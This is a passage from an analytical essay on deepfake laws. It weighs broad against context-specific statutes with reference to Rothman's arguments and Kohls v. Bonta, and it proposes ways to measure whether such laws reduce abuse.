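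She also warns that context-specific laws may be more likely to fail in court, because they cover too little of the problem they claim to address. Her example is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a judge struck down California's election law partly because it penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A broader law would not have that defect, but the judge suggested several narrower alternatives, such as a law limited to falsehoods about voting procedures. A law that covered deceptive fakes in every setting would restrict more speech than California's did, which would give judges other reasons to object.

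Rothman also complains that legislators treat deepfakes as "one single monolith". This is consistent with her view, because her questions about permission and deception separate deepfakes by type instead of by context. But context can still affect how serious a deepfake is, so a legislature could accept her advice on overlapping definitions and keep a separate offence, with heavier penalties, for sexual images.

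### Missing evidence on outcomes

This debate is mostly about the content of papers and statutes and very little about results, so it doesn't show whether the 122 laws have prevented thousands of fakes or almost none. Even a well-designed law can fail for reasons unrelated to how it groups deepfakes. For example, Rothman notes that a federal district court has cast doubt on the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules by suggesting that Section 230 may still shield platforms from liability.

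To find out whether broad or separate laws work better, researchers would need to know how many people each kind of law has helped, how quickly platforms removed the images, and whether abuse fell. States passed their laws at different times, so researchers may be able to compare changes in victimisation between early and late adopters. If Denmark's bill becomes law, other European countries could serve as a comparison. The ten-country survey of 2023 included Denmark, so researchers could repeat its questions there to see whether the answers have changed.

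Counts of detection papers show what researchers chose to work on, but not whether any newsroom, bank or platform used the detectors they built. A funder who moved money from detecting forged faces to detecting deepfakes in live calls would have to measure whether fewer people lost their savings, not just whether more papers appeared.

Complaints to the police would be a poor measure in either case. They could rise after a new law because abuse had increased, or because the law gave victims a reason to report it. Repeated surveys of the same population would help distinguish between these explanations.
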